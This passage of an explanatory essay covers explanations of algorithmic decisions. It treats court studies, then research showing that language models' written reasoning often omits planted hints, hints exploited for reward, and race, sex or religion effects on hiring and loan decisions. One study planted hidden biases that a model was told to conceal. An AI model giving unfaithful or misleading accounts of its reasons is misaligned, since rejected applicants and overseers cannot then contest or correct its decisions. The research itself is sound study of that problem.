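Judges also have to decide how far to trust a score. In the United States, some use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, and a framework that turns the score into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) examined how judges responded to counterfactual explanations of these recommendations. Such an explanation might be that the recommendation would have been different if the defendant had had fewer previous convictions.

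The judges had trouble seeing why an imaginary defendant should affect their decision about a real one. They responded the same way after extra training, so the researchers suspect a basic conflict between counterfactuals and judicial reasoning. A refused loan applicant can use a counterfactual because she may be able to change her circumstances before applying again, but a judge has to decide the case as it stands.

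Some judges said they concentrated on the details of the case, not the score. The researchers doubt that this fully describes how the judges decided, since even these judges often deferred to the score, and earlier experiments found that people underestimate how much an algorithm's advice affects them. Asking judges whether they rely on a score is therefore not a good way to measure overreliance.

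### Imagining an unfavourable judgment

Someone who loses in court uses an explanation differently, because she may have to decide whether to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI system worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release on the study, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

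| Average rating out of 7 | No explanation | How the system worked | How it reached the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 (both groups) | 4.22 (both groups) |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 (both groups) | 3.60 (both groups) |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

The rise in trust was large, but it only brought people to about the middle of the scale, and they were still more inclined to appeal than not. All of them were imagining a case in which they had nothing at stake, and it is easier to say you would appeal than to do it when an appeal costs money.

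Explanations seem to have worked largely by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations help people understand the system and signal that the court respects their need to understand. People deserve respect even when they lose, which is a good reason for a court to explain its decisions. But an inaccurate explanation can also signal respect, and it might reassure the losing party just as much.

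Other experiments have found similar effects on perceived fairness. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested three scenarios of decisions by public bodies with 4,250 participants and found that giving reasons made the decisions seem fairer. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing and a more interpretable decision both narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. A hearing also lets the person correct a mistake.

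### Fewer appeals, and which ones

A drop in appeals is good if people give up hopeless ones, but bad if they accept decisions a higher court would have overturned. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and half the people appeal when they get no explanation. The next table compares two explanations that each reduce appeals from 500 to 400.

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong decisions | Appeals against the 900 right decisions | All appeals |
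|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Explanation that helps people find mistakes | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The first explanation leads ten more people not to appeal a wrong decision, while the second leads 30 more people to appeal one. A court that counted only appeals, or measured only trust, couldn't tell the two explanations apart. The press release's figures have the same limitation because they don't separate right decisions from wrong ones. To find out which kind of explanation they had, researchers would need to put mistakes in some of the cases and compare people's intention to appeal when there is a mistake and when there isn't. They already do this when they measure overreliance on medical advice.

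The effect on trust also gives deployers a dangerous incentive. In the court study, a vague account of how the system works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation lowered it by 0.93 points. If vague explanations reassure people about as well as specific ones, a deployer that wants fewer complaints has little reason to give the specific ones, which people need to look for mistakes in their own cases.

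*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) measures explanations partly by whether they help people denounce a decision. The study asked 800 people to respond to a simulated credit refusal and recorded whether they thought it fair, trusted it, criticised it or were willing to challenge it. Of the participants, 46 per cent made a negative comment and none made a positive one. By this standard, an explanation that provokes criticism may be a good one. But encouraging complaints is a poor general aim, because an applicant who challenges a sound refusal wastes her time.

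People do see explanations as a way to challenge decisions. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) wanted explanations so they could find incorrect data, expose discrimination or learn how to improve a credit score. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." This is consistent with the court study, since the same information can persuade one person that she has no case and show another that she has a strong one.

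How well people can judge fairness also depends on how much of the system they understand. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained the Austrian employment algorithm to 30 people and asked them to discuss its fairness. Being a woman could lower a job-seeker's predicted chances of finding work. The agency planned, at least in theory, to give more support to people with lower predictions, but to refer those in the lowest group to another facility. Someone who knew only about the prediction could reasonably call the system discriminatory, while someone who also knew about these plans could reasonably disagree. The detail and reasoning in participants' arguments about fairness varied with how well they understood the system.

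Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that affected people also need the deployer's justification for its decision, such as its reasons for counting a job-seeker's age against her. She can then decide whether to dispute a fact in her file or the rule itself, which she may have to take to a different body. Kolarova and Schmude want justifications to be open to challenge, so a reassuring letter that gave her nothing to dispute would not meet their standard.

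Some evidence comes from people with a real stake in the result, though it isn't about AI. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt the court had treated them more fairly trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome (standardised coefficient −0.45). This fits the Irish researchers' account of why explanations build trust. But the survey can't show that fair treatment caused the difference, since defendants may also judge a hearing more kindly when they like its result.

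The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how organisations evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study in a UK justice setting of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. The evaluations it covered mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks. A court that introduced such a tool could start to fill this gap by recording which explanation each person received, whether they appealed and whether the appeal succeeded. It would also have to review a sample of cases from people who did not appeal, because an explanation might have persuaded some of them to accept a mistake.

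## Language models that explain their own decisions

An organisation that wants a reassuring explanation for every decision can now get one from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Suppose an employer gives the model a résumé and a job description, and asks whether to interview the applicant and why. The model might reply that the applicant has solid experience but, unlike the strongest candidates, has never worked with cloud software. This explanation meets most of Miller's criteria, since it contrasts her with people who got an interview, picks out one cause and uses words she understands. She could also ask follow-up questions. But the model could have written the same explanation even if her name had made the difference.

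A language model usually writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, the answer can depend on that reasoning. If it answers first and gives reasons afterwards, the reasons come too late to have affected the answer. Reasons given afterwards may still describe the answer's causes correctly, and reasoning written beforehand may leave out some causes, so researchers have to test both.

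### Planting a hint

Researchers can't usually read the true reason for an answer from a language model's internal numbers, so they plant one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The disclosure rate is

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the stated reasons attribute to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

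Turpin and colleagues published the first well-known result in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models cues, such as attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the sample questions so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length before answering. By Young's account, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to lack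 of space. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young then gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 switched answers, as judged by another language model. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

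| What the hint claimed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The remaining hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The professor's opinion is probably the hint most like something that might appear in a hiring prompt, such as a note that the director liked a candidate. Nearly half the time, the reasoning did not acknowledge the professor's opinion.

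DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8 per cent of the hints that influenced it in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. This doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader standard, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. Comparisons within his study are fairer. DeepSeek's newer V3.2-Speciale disclosed 89.9 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3 per cent, against 56.3 per cent for the older QwQ-32B from the same family. Both newer models also had higher rates under a second way of judging the reasoning, although the rates themselves were different. Two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, but the results are encouraging.

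### What the reader gets to see

Many of these models write their reasoning in one block of text and their answer in another, and a company may show users only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong answer that a hint had suggested, and searched both blocks for words connected with the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
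|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used hint words in its reasoning in 93 per cent of 819 cases, but never in its answer. An employer that keeps the reasoning and sends applicants only the answer could therefore have the information a rejected applicant needs.

These figures are rough because Young's search words included "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can easily occur in an answer to a science question, and because the search would miss a paraphrased hint. The prompt also told the models to select one answer, so some final texts may have been too short to contain any reasons. The hint tests are therefore better evidence about reasoning written before an answer than about the justifications models give when asked.

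### Two applicants with one résumé

Screening job candidates is closer to a real decision than answering exam questions with planted hints. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés of people in information technology, changing only details that signalled race or sex, such as names and pronouns. Every prompt warned against bias. With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added a description of the company from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

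In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision. Its reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases.

One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military and government, and a degree in electrical engineering. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, with the explanation that the core skills would transfer to a private company. When the name was Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the résumé's outdated format, the government and military background and the lack of experience at a modern technology company. An applicant who got the second explanation might spend a year trying to gain that experience, although the model had recommended interviewing Tamika Williams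 without it.

A single reversal could be a fluke, because a borderline decision may flip after any small change to the prompt, but a consistent gap across many résumés is much harder to explain that way. Karvonen and Marks also found evidence inside four open-weight models. They compared the models' internal activity on texts about people of different races and sexes and found the direction in which it differed. Then, as the model read each résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, so information about race and sex had very probably been affecting the decisions.

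The gap in favour of Black candidates is the reverse of what experiments with human recruiters have found. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports the same advantages for female and Black candidates across 29 models and 177 occupations, but a penalty for disabled candidates. These effects were weak before alignment, the later training developers use to make a model behave as they want, so an employer can't assume that such training has removed the influence of protected traits.

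Reading a language model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is an unreliable way to detect bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not strongly correlated with bias in the answers.

### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits they wanted to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, designed a procedure that also looks for factors nobody has thought of. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might matter. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without. The model under test then decides on every version, and the procedure calculates

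$$\Delta=\frac{D^+-D^-}{n},$$

where $D^+$ is the number of applications it accepts only with the attribute, $D^-$ is the number it accepts only without it, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the difference is statistically significant, another model checks the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. The procedure reports an attribute as an unmentioned influence if no more than 30 per cent of these cases cite it.

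The researchers tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. On loans, five of the seven favoured women by about two percentage points, but their explanations didn't mention this. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (roughly 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications). Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it described the ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points, a bias that a lender might never have thought to test for.

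An explanation that mentions an applicant's race or sex may still be false. Grok 4.1 Fast looked the most open because its explanations often mentioned applicants' likely race or sex, but Arcuschin and colleagues counted a mention even if the explanation described the trait as irrelevant, as Grok's sometimes did for loan applications. If the trait did change the decision, that description was false, and arguably worse than not mentioning the trait at all.

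Another weakness of the procedure is that a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed attributes for this reason. The procedure also misses some biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain attributes and hide this in its reasoning, the procedure detected 85 per cent of the planted biases.

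Not every model shows a racial gap in its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of loan applications and got approval rates of 27.27 per cent with typically white names and 27.13 per cent with typically Black ones. Changing the name affected only 22 decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one. But Karvonen and Marks found that a few added details could create a gap in the same model, so a lender would have to test the exact prompt it uses.

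### The case for self-explanation

Written reasoning should be more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. For example, a model calculating a benefit payment from several changes in income may need to write down each intermediate sum and use it in the next step. A mistake in a sum would lead to a wrong payment, and a reader could find the mistake. Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening is different because a model can easily produce a plausible reason for either decision. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even necessary reasoning may leave out something that affects the answer.

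Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. So evidence that a model relies on its reasoning when doing arithmetic would not show that it does so when making hiring decisions.

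The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They argue that hint tests are becoming uninformative because newer models are less easily misled. This may be true of the most capable models, though Young's hints still changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

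For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two facts, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is its accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

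If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 0.3.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The researchers randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, and they reached the same conclusion using reasoning written before the answer. The result is therefore relevant to accounts written either before or after the answer.

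Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers also replaced the models' explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model family. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about that model that other models lack, though most of the benefit came from having a good explanation from any model.

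For each model, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These findings are compatible with the hiring results. Suppose an applicant's race changes a model's decision in 5 per cent of cases, and experience and qualifications determine the rest. An explanation that mentions only experience and qualifications would help people predict nearly all the decisions, so it would score well on average. But it would omit the fact a rejected applicant most needs to contest the result. Predicting a model's decisions is also closer to fidelity than to faithfulness, as with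 the postcode model in the first section.

People also misreport their own reasons. In the study of pretrial risk scores, some judges said they concentrated on the details of the case, yet often deferred to the score. It would be unfair to reject a model's account for failing a standard that a human recruiter might fail too. But an employer can run a model again on the same résumé with another name, which it can't do with a recruiter who remembers the first version, so it has less excuse for passing on the model's account unchecked, especially if the model screens thousands of people.

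### The square root of nine

The Dutch data protection authority says in draft guidance that asking a language model to explain itself does not produce a valid explanation under the GDPR. According to PPC Land, its reason is that the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. The authority gives the example of a model that answers "3" when asked for the root of 9, and then explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. The authority says this explanation describes the answer, not the system.

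The example shows what is missing. "Three times three is nine" is true whether the model calculated the square root, repeated a sentence from its training data or guessed. In Miller's terms, it justifies the answer without giving its cause. It would still do quite well on the test by Mayne and colleagues, because someone who read it would expect the model to answer "4" for the square root of 16, and would probably be right, without knowing anything about how the model works.

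But the example makes self-explanation look safer than it is. Anyone can check that three times three is nine, so a person who only wants the root doesn't need to know how the model found it. A rejected job applicant can't check the decision that way. "You lack experience at a modern technology company" may be true of her and relevant to the job, even if her lack of experience made no difference to the decision.

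The authority's reasoning is also a little too sweeping. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, which is evidence that a model can convey something about how it decides. A better reason for the rule is that nobody can tell from the text alone which explanations are accurate. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure an organisation actually applied, and an untested explanation from the model can't establish what that procedure was.

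An employer can test the model's explanation. If the model gives a lack of cloud experience as the reason, the employer can add that experience to the résumé and run the model again. The employer should also change the name and other details that ought not to matter. PPC Land describes a case in the draft where such a comparison would have been decisive. A Finnish man whose loan application was automatically refused asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

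A stated reason can pass the first of these tests and still make bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines language models' explanations of refused requests in systems with fully readable rules. When several reasons are each enough for a refusal, correcting only the one in the explanation still leaves the request refused. The applicant under rule A in the first section has the same problem.

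### Letting a language model write the letter

A lender can avoid some of these problems by making the decision with an ordinary credit model and using a language model only to put the reasons into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from another model's SHAP values. The letter tells the applicant that her estimated risk was 70 per cent, against a limit of 25 per cent. The main reason it gives is that she asked for 48 months to repay, whereas approved applicants took about 18 on average. It advises her to ask for a term closer to 18 months.

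The study rates this letter as fully faithful because it reports the SHAP values, their signs and their order correctly. This check is useful, and a lender could automate it. But the letter is faithful only to SHAP, which may misdescribe the credit model. The lender would also have to run that model with 18 months to find out whether the advice would get her approved.

### A language model built from named concepts

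Another option is to build a language model whose workings people can partly read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who helped devise the randomisation test for saliency maps.

The team first needed a vocabulary of concepts. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with them. The team then added a layer just before the model's output that represents its internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. In simplified form, the score for a possible next token $y$ is

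$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_k a_k\,(v_k\cdot W_y)+r\cdot W_y.$$

Here $a_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $v_k$ is the direction that represents it, and $W_y$ is the set of weights that turns the internal state into a score for $y$. The remainder $r$ covers whatever the named concepts don't capture. Because the score is a sum, each concept's contribution is exact, whereas LIME would have to estimate it. A developer can weaken a concept and see how the output changes. The model can also trace its output to parts of the prompt and to training data.

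Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of the gap may come from training with less computing power rather than from the concept layer. The layer contains 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and the team expects that share to fall below 1 per cent in the largest models. In experiments at different scales, the loss in performance was small and did not increase with model size, while the concepts matched human labels more closely in larger models. These are the developer's own results, and 8 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026.

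The sum also leaves part of the process unexplained. It shows how much a concept such as "military service" contributed to the next word, but a large neural network still determines how strongly that concept is present, and some of the score comes from the remainder. A hiring decision may depend on many words of reasoning, each with its own sum. A good test would be to give Steerling-8B the paired résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study and see whether concepts related to race or sex contribute to the decisions that change with the name.
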